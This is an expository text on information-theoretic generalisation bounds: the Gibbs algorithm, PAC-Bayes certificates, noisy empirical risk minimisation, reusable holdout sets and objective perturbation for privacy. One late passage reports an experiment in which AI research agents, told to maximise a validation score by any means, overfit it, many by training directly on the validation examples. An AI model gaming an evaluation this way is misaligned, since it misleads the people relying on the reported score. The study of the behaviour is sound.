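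That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the weighted bound adds up the absolute values of the same terms whose signed sum is the gap. The two can differ only when some terms are negative. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues describe their figures as descriptive comparisons, not certificates. They needed dozens of networks for each set of pairs, and the losses on all the ghosts, to get numbers that match a gap they had already measured.

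## Penalising the information directly: the Gibbs algorithm

To penalise information as Xu and Raginsky propose, one looks for the conditional distribution P(W|S) that minimises

E[Lₛ(W)] + I(S;W)/β,

where β is a positive number fixed in advance. It acts as an exchange rate. At β = 100, an extra nat of information is worth having only if it lowers the expected training loss by more than 0.01.

Solving this problem requires knowing the data distribution, because mutual information compares the algorithm's output for one sample with its average output over all possible samples, and that average depends on the distribution. For the coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, with a sample of one flip and β = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, the exact solution ignores the flip and always guesses 1. Its output carries no information about the flip, and its training and population losses are both 0.10. However, choosing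 this rule requires already knowing that the coin favours 1.

### A penalty that needs only the sample

Xu and Raginsky get round this by choosing a fixed distribution Q over hypotheses, called the prior, before seeing any data. They then penalise the relative entropy between the algorithm's output distribution and Q. On average over samples,

E[D(P(W|S)‖Q)] = I(S;W) + D(P(W)‖Q).

The last term is never negative, so the new penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information. The two are equal if Q matches the algorithm's average output.

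Both the training loss and the new penalty can be computed from one sample at a time, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each sample. Fix a sample, let P be any candidate distribution over hypotheses, and define

G(w) = Q(w)·exp(−β·Lₛ(w)) / Z, where Z = E_Q[exp(−β·Lₛ(W))].

Writing out D(P‖G) and rearranging gives

E_P[Lₛ(W)] + D(P‖Q)/β = D(P‖G)/β − (ln Z)/β.

On the right-hand side, only D(P‖G) depends on P, and it reaches its minimum of zero when P = G. The solution is therefore to draw w with probability proportional to Q(w)·exp(−β·Lₛ(w)). This is the Gibbs algorithm, named after a distribution from statistical physics in which β is the inverse temperature. The random draw is the final hypothesis, so the noise stays in the output.

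At β = 0 the algorithm draws from Q regardless of the data, and as β grows it approaches empirical risk minimisation. For example, if two hypotheses have equal prior probability and their training losses differ by 0.01, the one with the lower loss is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at β = 100 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 1,000. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and β = n, the Gibbs distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Simeone and Romano point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for fine-tuning language models, minimises an objective of the same form, with the pretrained model as Q and the negative reward as the loss.

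The noisy copier from the coin example is a Gibbs algorithm. With a uniform prior over the two guesses and β = ln 3, the guess that matches the observed flip is three times as likely as the other, so the algorithm guesses the opposite of what it observed with probability 1/4. On the 90 per cent coin its population loss is 0.34, against 0.10 for the exact solution of the original problem. The whole difference arises because the Gibbs algorithm uses a uniform prior, while the exact solution uses knowledge of the coin.

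### Guarantees on the gap and the loss

For this algorithm there is an exact formula for the generalisation error. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, proved that

E[gap] = [I(S;W) + J(S;W)]/β,

where J(S;W) is the relative entropy with its arguments swapped, D(P(S)·P(W)‖P(S,W)). Its usual name is lautum information, "mutual" spelt backwards.

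To prove this, we write I + J as the expected value of ln P(W|S) under the joint distribution minus its expected value when S and W are independent. For the Gibbs algorithm, ln P(W|S) = ln Q(W) − β·Lₛ(W) − ln Z. The first term depends only on W and the last only on S, so their expectations are the same in both cases and cancel. This leaves β times the difference in expected training loss, which is β times the generalisation error. For the noisy copier with a fair coin, I = 0.131 and J = 0.144, and their sum divided by ln 3 is 0.25, the true gap.

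Since neither information term can be negative, the Gibbs algorithm never has a negative generalisation error. A simple upper bound follows as well. Write g for the generalisation error of a loss between 0 and 1. The exact formula gives I(S;W) ≤ βg, and the basic bound gives g² ≤ I(S;W)/(2n). Together they give

g ≤ β/(2n).

With β = 100 and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.005. Xu and Raginsky's first argument uses a privacy property of the Gibbs algorithm to show that I(S;W) ≤ 2β, which gives a weaker limit of √(β/n), or 0.1.

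Since a β near zero also makes the gap tiny, the loss needs a guarantee of its own. Suppose the hypotheses can be listed, and let w* be the one with the lowest population loss. The rule "always output w*" has an expected training loss of L(w*) and a relative entropy to Q of ln(1/Q(w*)). The Gibbs algorithm minimises the penalised objective, so its expected training loss is at most L(w*) + ln(1/Q(w*))/β. Adding the bound on the gap gives

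E[L(W)] ≤ L(w*) + ln(1/Q(w*))/β + β/(2n).

For k equally likely hypotheses, the two extra terms are ln k/β and β/(2n). Their sum is smallest at β = √(2n ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k/n). With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, β is about 372 and the excess loss is at most 0.037. (Xu and Raginsky set β = 2√(n ln k) and give √(ln k/n), but substituting that β into the inequality gives 1.5√(ln k/n).) Plain empirical risk minimisation has a guarantee of √(ln k/(2n)), or 0.019, which is half as large, so the penalty does not improve the guarantee when there is no reason to prefer any hypothesis.

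The Gibbs algorithm can help if the prior is good. Xu and Raginsky rank the hypotheses in order of preference, give the i-th a prior probability of 6/(π²i²), and set β = √n. If the best hypothesis is i-th in the ranking, the excess loss is at most (2 ln i + 1)/√n. For n = 10,000, this bound is 0.010 if the best hypothesis comes first and 0.024 if it comes second. The advantage is clearer with an infinite list, where the Gibbs guarantee stays finite but √(ln k/(2n)) becomes infinite.

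### The prior and the noise in mean estimation

The Gibbs algorithm both pulls the output towards the prior and adds sampling noise. We can separate these two effects in the mean-estimation problem with squared loss and examples of variance v. If M is the sample average, the training loss of w is (w − M)² plus a constant.

The first case is a flat prior, which gives every point on the line equal weight. It is not a true probability distribution, but the Gibbs formula still works. The output density is proportional to exp(−β(w − M)²), a Gaussian centred on M with variance 1/(2β). This is the noisy average again, with t = 1/(2β), and its gap is 2v/n for every β.

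Now let the prior be Gaussian with centre m and variance τ². The output is again Gaussian, with centre aM + (1 − a)m and variance a/(2β), where

a = τ² / (τ² + 1/(2β)).

The output now weights the sample average by a, which is less than 1, so the gap falls to 2av/n. The table uses v = 1, n = 100, β = 50 and τ² = 0.01, which gives a = 1/2. The algorithm in the last row outputs the centre of the Gibbs distribution instead of a sample from it, which is the same as minimising the training loss plus a quadratic penalty on the distance from m.

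| Output | I(S;W), nats | Gap | Population loss, m = μ | m off by 0.1 | m off by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | infinite | 0.02 | 1.0100 | 1.0100 | 1.0100 |
| Gibbs, flat prior | 0.35 | 0.02 | 1.0200 | 1.0200 | 1.0200 |
| Gibbs, Gaussian prior | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.0075 | 1.0100 | 1.0700 |
| Centre of the Gibbs distribution, Gaussian prior | infinite | 0.01 | 1.0025 | 1.0050 | 1.0650 |

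The prior halves the gap, but this improves the estimate only if m is close to the true mean. The sampling noise again does not change the gap, and it adds 0.005 to the population loss in every column.

Even among Gibbs algorithms, mutual information does not reliably indicate the size of the gap here. Aminian and colleagues show that if the data have some other distribution with the same variance, I(S;W) falls and the lautum information rises by the same amount, so the gap does not change.

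### Large β and random labels

As β grows, a approaches 1 and the gap in mean estimation approaches 2v/n, but the general bound for bounded losses, β/(2n), keeps growing. For a classifier with two balanced classes, this bound is uninformative once β reaches n, and large networks may need β above n to fit their training data closely.

A better formula in β and n alone could not fix this. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, observe that such bounds hold equally for random labels. A large network can fit those too, and then its true gap is close to 1/2. To tell the two cases apart, a bound has to use the data. They do this with an identity from statistical physics. The derivative of −ln Z with respect to β is the mean training loss of the Gibbs distribution at that β, so

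D(G‖Q) = ∫₀^β [mean training loss at γ − mean training loss at β] dγ.

On a plot of mean training loss against β, the relative entropy is the area between the curve and its final level. This area is larger when the loss drops only at large β than when it drops at small β, even if the final training loss is the same.

The experiments are consistent with this. Maurer and colleagues trained a network on 8,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. With the true labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at β = 500 and to 0.1 at β = 1,000. With random labels, it was about 0.1 at β = 64,000, eight times n, and the bound was still correctly above 0.5. These numbers are not rigorous, because Maurer and colleagues could only approximate the Gibbs distribution, using gradient descent with added noise. Existing theory would have required step sizes of around 10⁻⁷ to guarantee the approximation.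 Instead, they rescaled the areas so that the bound for random labels was at least 1/2, and applied the same factor to the true labels.

### PAC-Bayes training

The same penalty appears in a bound that people can compute. Fix a prior Q before seeing the sample. Then for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every distribution P over hypotheses satisfies

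E_P[L(W)] ≤ E_P[Lₛ(W)] + √([D(P‖Q) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n)).

This is a PAC-Bayesian bound. Unlike the mutual-information bound, it applies to the sample in hand rather than to an average over samples, and its right-hand side does not depend on the unknown distribution. Simeone and Romano give a version that is linear in the relative entropy, and the Gibbs distribution minimises this version exactly. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that a Gibbs distribution also optimises the tighter Seeger–Langford version.

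Since exact draws from the Gibbs distribution of a large network are out of reach, PAC-Bayes training restricts P to a simpler family. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), each weight has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every training step draws standard Gaussian noise V, sets the weight to μ + σV, evaluates the bound with a capped cross-entropy in place of the error rate, and adjusts both μ and σ by gradient descent. If the prior for a weight has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, that weight contributes

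½ · [ln(σ₀²/σ²) + (μ − μ₀)²/σ₀² + σ²/σ₀² − 1]

to the relative entropy. Moving a weight away from its starting point is costly, and so is pinning it down more precisely than the prior does. The final certificate is an upper limit on the error rate of a classifier that draws fresh weights for each prediction.

Maurer and colleagues compared their method with these objectives on MNIST with all ten digits, using a fully connected network and priors that did not depend on the data.

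| Training method | Training error, % | Test error, % | Bound, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root bound, as above | 15.3 | 14.1 | 33.0 |
| Quadratic form of the bound | 9.5 | 9.2 | 31.6 |
| Form with an adjustable trade-off λ | 7.4 | 7.3 | 32.8 |
| Relative entropy given a tenth of its weight or less | 2.4 | 2.9 | 55.2 |
| Approximate Gibbs sampling (rescaled bound) | 1.2 | 3.4 | 24.7 |

In the first four rows, the training and test errors are within about a percentage point of each other, so the full penalty had hardly any gap to remove. It lowered the bound from 55 per cent to about 32 per cent but at least doubled the test error.

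Some of the added error comes from the noise itself. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, trained a similar MNIST network with a tighter form of the bound. Its test error was 16.3 per cent with randomly drawn weights and 9.6 per cent with every weight set to its mean, though the certificate covers only the random version. After tuning the coefficient on the relative entropy, they certified an error of at most 31.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where guessing has an error rate of 90 per cent, their best certificate was 73.8 per cent, for a network of only 9,946 parameters. In a slightly deeper network, two of their three objectives penalised the relative entropy so strongly that it fell to zero, so the distribution of the weights stayed at the prior and the network learned nothing.

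Certificates are much better if the prior is trained on part of the data and the certificate is computed on the rest. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) pretrained on 20 per cent of the training data for MNIST and 60 or 70 per cent for CIFAR-10. The resulting random networks had a test error of 0.8 per cent on MNIST, with a certified limit of 2.3 per cent, and a test error of 11.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, with a certified limit of 14.0 per cent. But on CIFAR-10 the relative entropy was just 1.6 nats, less than the roughly 10 nats that the formula adds for 99 per cent confidence. The penalised stage had barely changed the network, so nearly all the learning took place in the pretraining, which had no information penalty. García-Pérez and colleagues leave out learned priors for this reason, arguing that on CIFAR-10 they amount to an ordinary split into training and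 test data.

Ordinary training still gives a more accurate network. Bazinet and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 to a CIFAR-10 test error of 5.8 per cent, about half that of the penalised network. They certified it indirectly, by bounding how often it disagrees with a second network that has its own certified error bound. The resulting limit on its error was 28.1 per cent when the second network was the PAC-Bayes network, and 17.4 per cent when it was one trained on a random subset of the data. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) lowers the limit for a normally trained ResNet-18 to 13.0 per cent, with a bound based on the quality of the network's internal representations. For a normally trained ResNet-50, it certifies an error of at most 12.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 44.6 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes.

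## Adding independent noise to the training loss of each hypothesis

The Gibbs algorithm computes every training loss exactly and then chooses a hypothesis at random. One can instead add noise to the losses and pick the lowest as usual. Xu and Raginsky call this noisy empirical risk minimisation, or noisy ERM. For each hypothesis w, the algorithm draws an independent random number N_w and outputs

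W = the w that minimises Lₛ(w) + N_w.

Without noise, the method is ordinary empirical risk minimisation, and with very large noise, its choice of hypothesis hardly depends on the data. The noise affects which hypothesis the method outputs.

### The proof for exponential noise

The hypotheses are numbered 1 to k in order of preference, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and Lᵢ is the population loss of hypothesis i. Xu and Raginsky analyse adding exponential noise Nᵢ with mean bᵢ to the training loss of hypothesis i.

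The output W depends on the sample S only through the k noisy losses, so by the data-processing inequality, I(S;W) is at most the mutual information between the exact and noisy losses. Since the noise draws are independent, this is at most the sum, over the k hypotheses, of the mutual information between each exact loss and its noisy version. This holds even though the exact losses all come from the same sample and may be correlated.

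To bound a single channel, compare the entropy of its output with the entropy of the noise. Among non-negative variables with mean m, the exponential has the highest differential entropy (the version of entropy for continuous variables), which is 1 + ln m. The noisy loss has mean Lᵢ + bᵢ, so its entropy is at most 1 + ln(Lᵢ + bᵢ). The noise alone accounts for 1 + ln bᵢ. The channel therefore carries at most the difference, ln(1 + Lᵢ/bᵢ), and the basic bound gives

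E[gap] ≤ √([ln(1 + L₁/b₁) + … + ln(1 + L_k/b_k)] / (2n)).

The noise also raises the training loss. Let w* be the hypothesis with the lowest population loss, and N* and b* its noise and mean noise. Because W has the lowest noisy loss, Lₛ(W) + N_W ≤ Lₛ(w*) + N*. The training loss of W thus exceeds that of w* by at most N* minus the smallest of the k noise draws. The smallest of several independent exponentials is itself exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of their rates, so

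E[Lₛ(W)] ≤ L(w*) + b* − 1/(1/b₁ + … + 1/b_k).

Adding the two inequalities gives a guarantee on the population loss.

### What the guarantee is worth

Xu and Raginsky set bᵢ = i^1.1/n^(1/3), so that hypotheses further down the ranking receive more noise. Any exponent above 1 keeps the sum of the 1/bᵢ finite for an infinite list. If the best hypothesis is i-th in the ranking, the expected population loss exceeds the lowest available by at most

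(i^1.1 + 3)/n^(1/3).

Even when the best hypothesis is ranked first, the noisy-ERM guarantee is 4/n^(1/3), or 0.4 for n = 1,000. The plain ERM guarantee, √(ln k/(2n)), is larger only if ln k exceeds 32n^(1/3). For n = 1,000, this requires ln k above 320, or about 10¹³⁹ hypotheses. A model with only fifteen 32-bit weights has that many, but both guarantees then allow an excess error of 0.4, which makes them nearly useless for a classifier. If the best hypothesis is ranked 100th, the noisy-ERM guarantee falls below 1 only when n exceeds 4 million.

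The slow rate comes from a trade-off in the proof. Noise of scale b adds about b to the training loss, while the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks only as 1/√(nb). The sum of the two is smallest when b is of order n^(−1/3).

Exponential noise also has a positive mean, bᵢ, so adding Nᵢ is the same as adding a fixed penalty bᵢ and then zero-mean noise Nᵢ − bᵢ. For n = 1,000, the penalty is 0.1 for the top-ranked hypothesis and nearly 16 for the hundredth, although no loss can exceed 1. The guarantee for an infinite list could therefore be due more to the ranking than to the randomness.

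An algorithm that minimises Lₛ(i) + √(ln i/n), which has a penalty but no noise, confirms this. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the population loss of hypothesis i exceeds its penalised training loss by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²)/i². The sum of these bounds over i is finite, and integrating it over t shows that the expected excess loss is at most (√(ln i) + 1.03)/√n, where i is now the rank of the best hypothesis. The table compares the guarantees for n = 10,000.

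| Algorithm | Best hypothesis ranked first | Best hypothesis ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy ERM, exponential noise | 0.186 | 0.724 |
| Gibbs algorithm, same ranking | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Fixed penalty, no noise | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Plain ERM, 1,000 hypotheses | 0.019 | 0.019 |

### The Gibbs algorithm as noisy ERM

Noisy ERM is capable of much better guarantees than the exponential version suggests, because the Gibbs algorithm is a special case of it. Let E_w be independent exponential variables with mean 1, and take

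N_w = [ln E_w − ln Q(w)]/β,

where Q is the prior and β the inverse temperature. Minimising Lₛ(w) + N_w is then the same as minimising E_w/r_w, with r_w = Q(w)·exp(−β·Lₛ(w)). Each ratio is exponential with rate r_w, and the smallest of several independent exponentials belongs to w with probability proportional to r_w. That is exactly the Gibbs distribution. Programmers use this construction, the Gumbel-max trick, to draw samples from such distributions.

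The formula also separates the fixed penalty −ln Q(w)/β, which is larger for hypotheses with lower prior probability, from the noise ln E_w/β, which has the same distribution for every hypothesis. Exponential noise combines these two effects.

### A thousand coin flips

The size of the actual effect is easy to calculate when there is nothing to learn. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all guess at random, with independent errors, so that every population loss is 0.5. On a sample of n = 100, each training loss is approximately Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05. The lowest of 1,000 such values is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so ERM has a gap of 3.24 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16.

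Now add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to each loss. The noisy losses have variance 0.05² + s², and the lowest one again lies about 3.24 of its own standard deviations below 0.5. On average, the training loss is responsible for a share of that deviation equal to its share of the variance. The gap is therefore

3.24 × 0.05²/√(0.05² + s²).

Noise of standard deviation 0.05 reduces it to 0.11, and noise of 0.15 reduces it to 0.05.

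For Gaussian noise, the summed-channel argument limits the mutual information to ½ ln(1 + 0.05²/s²) nats per classifier, or 500·ln(1 + 0.05²/s²) in total. This total is lower than the trivial limit of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats only if s is above about 0.42. When s is about 0.42, the noise has cut the generalisation gap to 0.02, but the bound on the gap is still 0.19.

The sum is so loose because it counts everything an observer could learn from all 1,000 noisy losses, while the algorithm reveals only which one is lowest. Xu and Raginsky mention strong data-processing inequalities, which limit how much information can survive a noisy step, as a way to sharpen such bounds. For Gaussian variables, at most a fraction 0.05²/(0.05² + s²) of the information survives. Since the position of the minimum carries at most ln 1,000 nats about the noisy losses, it carries at most that fraction of ln 1,000 nats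 about the exact ones.

| Noise s | Actual gap | Bound from ln k | Summed-channel bound | Strong data-processing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.162 | 0.186 | infinite | 0.186 |
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.186 | 1.316 | 0.131 |
| 0.15 | 0.051 | 0.186 | 0.513 | 0.059 |
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.186 | 0.158 | 0.018 |

The last column is within 15 per cent of the actual gap at every noise level. Mutual information therefore describes the effect of the noise well here, and the weakness in the original proof is the summed-channel step.

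Adding noise doesn't produce a better classifier, since every choice has a population loss of 0.5. We can see the harm the noise does by replacing one of the 1,000 classifiers with one whose true error rate is 0.30.

| Noise s | Chance of choosing the good classifier | Training loss | Population loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 35% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
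| 0.15 | 3% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

A moderate amount of noise now makes the gap larger. Plain ERM usually picks the good classifier, whose low training loss mostly reflects a low true loss, whereas the noisy version more often picks a random guesser that did well on the training data by luck. With more noise the gap returns to 0.05, but the algorithm then almost never picks the good classifier.

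### Why the noise disappears in gradient training

Noisy ERM needs a separate random number for every hypothesis. That is practical for a list of 1,000 classifiers, but a neural network has far too many possible weight vectors to compare one by one. Networks instead learn by gradient descent, which uses the slope of the loss rather than its value.

Suppose a programmer adds a random number N to the loss at each training step. If N does not depend on the weights, then

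∇[Lₛ(w) + N] = ∇Lₛ(w),

because the gradient of a constant is zero. The weights follow exactly the same path as before, and I(S;W) does not change. The printed loss values look noisier, but the network is identical. To affect the training, the added term must vary with the weights, and it must vary smoothly enough to have a gradient. Independent draws at neighbouring weight vectors do not, so the noise has to take another form, such as a random linear function of the weights.

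There is little evidence on noisy loss values in deep-network training, probably for this reason. The studies of random perturbation that *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) reviews add noise to the weights or the gradients. *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues, 2026) also perturbs the weights. Noise in the loss value can still matter when a procedure compares values, for example to decide when to stop training or which of several trained networks to keep.

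Choosing hyperparameters, the settings a programmer fixes before training, is the most common such comparison. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a study of support vector machines on 118 datasets that found serious overfitting to the validation score, especially with little data. It also reports that splitting the data into new training and validation sets for each candidate helps when data are scarce. A new split gives each candidate a different random error, somewhat like N_w. But this error comes from the data, so the proof for independent noise does not cover it.

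### Noisy answers from a holdout set

Adding noise to loss values is most clearly useful for protecting a holdout set, the data an analyst sets aside to check a model. The first check is unbiased because the model does not depend on the holdout data. But if the analyst uses the result to design the next model, that model depends on the holdout data too. After many rounds, the analyst can overfit the holdout set as easily as the training set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues write in *The reusable holdout* that, before their method, the only safe general solution was to collect new data for each round.

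The summed-channel argument fits this problem better than it fits noisy ERM, because the analyst really does see each noisy value. Russo and Zou study an analyst who asks for k averages over n data points, choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. Suppose each exact answer is Gaussian with variance σ²/n, and the system adds Gaussian noise of variance ω²/n. Each answer then reveals at most σ²/(2ω²) nats, so k answers reveal at most kσ²/(2ω²). The resulting bias is at most σ²√k/(ω√n), while the noise itself causes an error of about ω/√n. These two are equal when ω² = σ²√k, and the total error is then of order

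σ·k^(1/4)/√n.

Without noise, the error can reach the order of σ·√(k/n). For k = n = 10,000 and σ = 1/2, the expressions give 0.05 with noise and 0.5 without it, ignoring constants. The noise makes each answer less accurate but allows about n² useful questions instead of about n.

The best-known algorithm of this kind adds noise more selectively. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call it Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to the training set but can consult the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each question, such as the error rate of a new classifier, Thresholdout does the following:

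- It calculates the answer on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, for example 0.04, plus random noise.
- If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training-set answer.
- If the difference is above, it returns the holdout answer plus fresh noise and deducts one from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst whose models do not overfit the training set therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout set except that the two agree.

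The guarantee relies on differential privacy, which requires that replacing any one record change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Dwork and colleagues prove that Thresholdout satisfies this with ε = 2B/(σn), where σ is now the scale of the noise. Differentially private outputs contain at most εn nats of information about the data, so the answers together reveal at most 2B/σ nats, however many questions the analyst asks. A more refined privacy argument allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than n².

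### The holdout experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a fair coin flip. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was at least one standard error from zero on each. The analyst then combined the k of these with the strongest training correlations into a classifier, giving each an equal vote in the direction of its correlation.

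No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50 per cent on these data. With k = 500 and an ordinary holdout set, the reported accuracy was over 63 per cent on both the training and holdout sets, averaged over 100 runs.

The figure follows from a short calculation. An attribute passes the filter by chance with probability 0.05, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. On the holdout set, their correlations with the label average about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Summed over 500 attributes, this shifts the mean of the vote total by about 7.6 towards the correct label, and the total has a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22. The total therefore has the right sign on about 63 per cent of holdout examples, but on only half of new ones.

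When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout set. The accuracy Thresholdout reported could still be wrong by up to 0.04, because it returns the training accuracy whenever the training and holdout accuracies agree to within the threshold. In another experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and a classifier using exactly those 20 would be about 61 per cent accurate. Thresholdout did not prevent the analyst from finding a good classifier in this case.

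As with noisy ERM, the proof requires far stronger conditions than the experiment met. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used Gaussian noise instead of the theorem's Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, and set parameters lower than the proof requires. For 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 0.1, 95 per cent confidence and a budget of 10, the theorem requires a holdout set of about 17 million examples. With the same accuracy and confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 530 examples for 1,000 questions fixed in advance.

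### Protection without noise

Thresholdout combines noise with a strict limit on what the analyst sees, and the limit is useful even without noise. In the same paper, Dwork and colleagues describe SparseValidate, which adds no noise and answers each question only with yes or no. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. It can tolerate about τ²n/ln m failed checks among m questions, where τ is the required accuracy. For n = 10,000, m = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, that is about 14 failed checks. Adding noise raises the tolerable number from roughly n to roughly n², so noise matters most for long investigations. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends Gaussian noise for many rounds of adaptive questions, and data splitting or the reusable holdout for few.

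Some of the advantage of randomness is unavoidable. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power needs only about n·log n questions to defeat any deterministic system that gives numerical answers. The analyst simulates the system on every dataset consistent with the answers so far, then finds a question for which any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of them. Once few datasets remain, the analyst can construct a question that overfits the real dataset. A deterministic system can answer about n² questions from an analyst with realistic computing power, assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist. It still adds noise to its answers, but generates that noise pseudorandomly from the data.

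Ordinary model development seems to be much less adversarial than these proofs assume. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave AI research agents eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents saw exact validation scores, in some tasks for several hundred rounds, yet their performance on separate data improved about as much as those scores. When the agents saw only whether each new model beat the previous best, they did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks.

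The one-bit version also has a usable guarantee. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories by the seventh improvement, so the history carries at most 16.5 nats of information about the validation set. For 5,000 validation examples, Bertran and colleagues calculate a 95 per cent margin of 4.7 percentage points. A sharper formula reduced the margins in their classification experiments to between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

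The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on separate data. Many of these agents trained directly on the validation examples, and noise in the reported score could not have prevented that.

Adaptive reuse caused more trouble in another experiment with AI-generated changes. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight modifications to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and tested them all on the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under existing selection rules, up to 20.7 per cent of the accepted changes did not improve performance on a separate set of 50,000 examples. Their method returns only the decision to accept or reject,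 adds no noise, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. It accepted no such changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

That protection makes real improvements harder to detect as the search gets longer. At an overall error level of 5 per cent, with 10,000 test examples and ten changes already accepted by round 200, their formula implies a detection threshold of about 2.8 percentage points for a change that affects 5 per cent of the answers. Smaller improvements would usually fail the test.

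## Adding a random linear term to a convex objective

A random constant added to the loss has no gradient, so the simplest random term that can affect gradient training is linear in the weights. Objective perturbation draws a random vector b once, before training, and outputs

W = the w that minimises Lₛ(w) + b·w/n + (Λ/2)·|w|².

The last term is a quadratic penalty of strength Λ. The random term has gradient b/n at every w, so it pushes the weights in the same direction throughout training, and its effect remains in the final hypothesis.

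The method comes from research on privacy. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed it for logistic regression in 2008, and Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended it to other linear classifiers. Their aim was to publish a classifier without exposing anyone in the training data. They used differential privacy, the condition behind Thresholdout's guarantee. In symbols, an algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples s and s′ that differ in one example, and any set E of hypotheses,

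P(A(s) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(A(s′) ∈ E).

At ε = 0.1, replacing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5 per cent. At ε = 8, it can multiply that probability by nearly 3,000. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-privacy, lets the probability exceed this bound by a small amount δ. Plain empirical risk minimisation generally fails the definition for every ε, because changing one record can change its output with certainty.

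### Why the proof needs convexity and an exact minimum

At the minimum the gradient of the whole objective is zero, so

b = −[∇ℓ(w, Z₁) + … + ∇ℓ(w, Zₙ)] − nΛw.

Anyone who knows the sample and the output can therefore work out b. If one example changes and the output stays the same, b must have changed by the difference between two gradients, which has length at most 2 if each gradient has length at most 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues draw b with density proportional to exp(−ε′|b|/2), so a change of length at most 2 alters the density by a factor of at most e^ε′.

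The map from b to w also stretches space by slightly different amounts for the two samples. If the second derivative of the loss is at most c (1/4 for logistic regression), this contributes a further factor of at most (1 + c/(nΛ))². The total privacy level is

ε = ε′ + 2 ln(1 + c/(nΛ)).

The penalty keeps the second term small, because it guarantees a minimum amount of curvature in every direction.

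Without convexity, the argument can fail. Suppose the training loss is (w² − a²)², with two equal minima at −a and a, where a depends on the data. Adding a linear term bw/n selects one of the minima and moves it away from zero, so no value of b can produce an output between −a and a. If another sample has a slightly smaller a, some outputs are possible under that sample but impossible under the first. The probability ratio is then infinite, however large the noise.

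If the optimiser stops early, the gradient is not zero and the equation for b does not hold. The usual fix, Approximate Minima Perturbation, stops once the gradient is small enough and adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights to hide the remaining error. In *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024) extended this fix to losses with unbounded gradients by clipping the gradients. They also found a decade-old gap in the standard proof, which did not account for the dependence between b and the minimiser. The privacy guarantee can get worse as the number of weights grows, unless the loss depends on w only through a single inner product with the features, as in logistic regression.

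### From privacy to information

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, supply the two steps that turn privacy into a bound on I(S;W). If an algorithm is ε-private, the relative entropy between its output distributions on two samples that differ in one example is at most ε²/2. For independent examples, these limits add up over the sample:

I(S;W) ≤ nε²/2.

Independence matters here, since their limit for dependent examples is n²ε²/2. Substituting the first limit into the basic bound for losses between 0 and 1 gives

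|E[gap]| ≤ ε/2.

The sample size cancels, so more data does not improve this guarantee unless ε falls as well.

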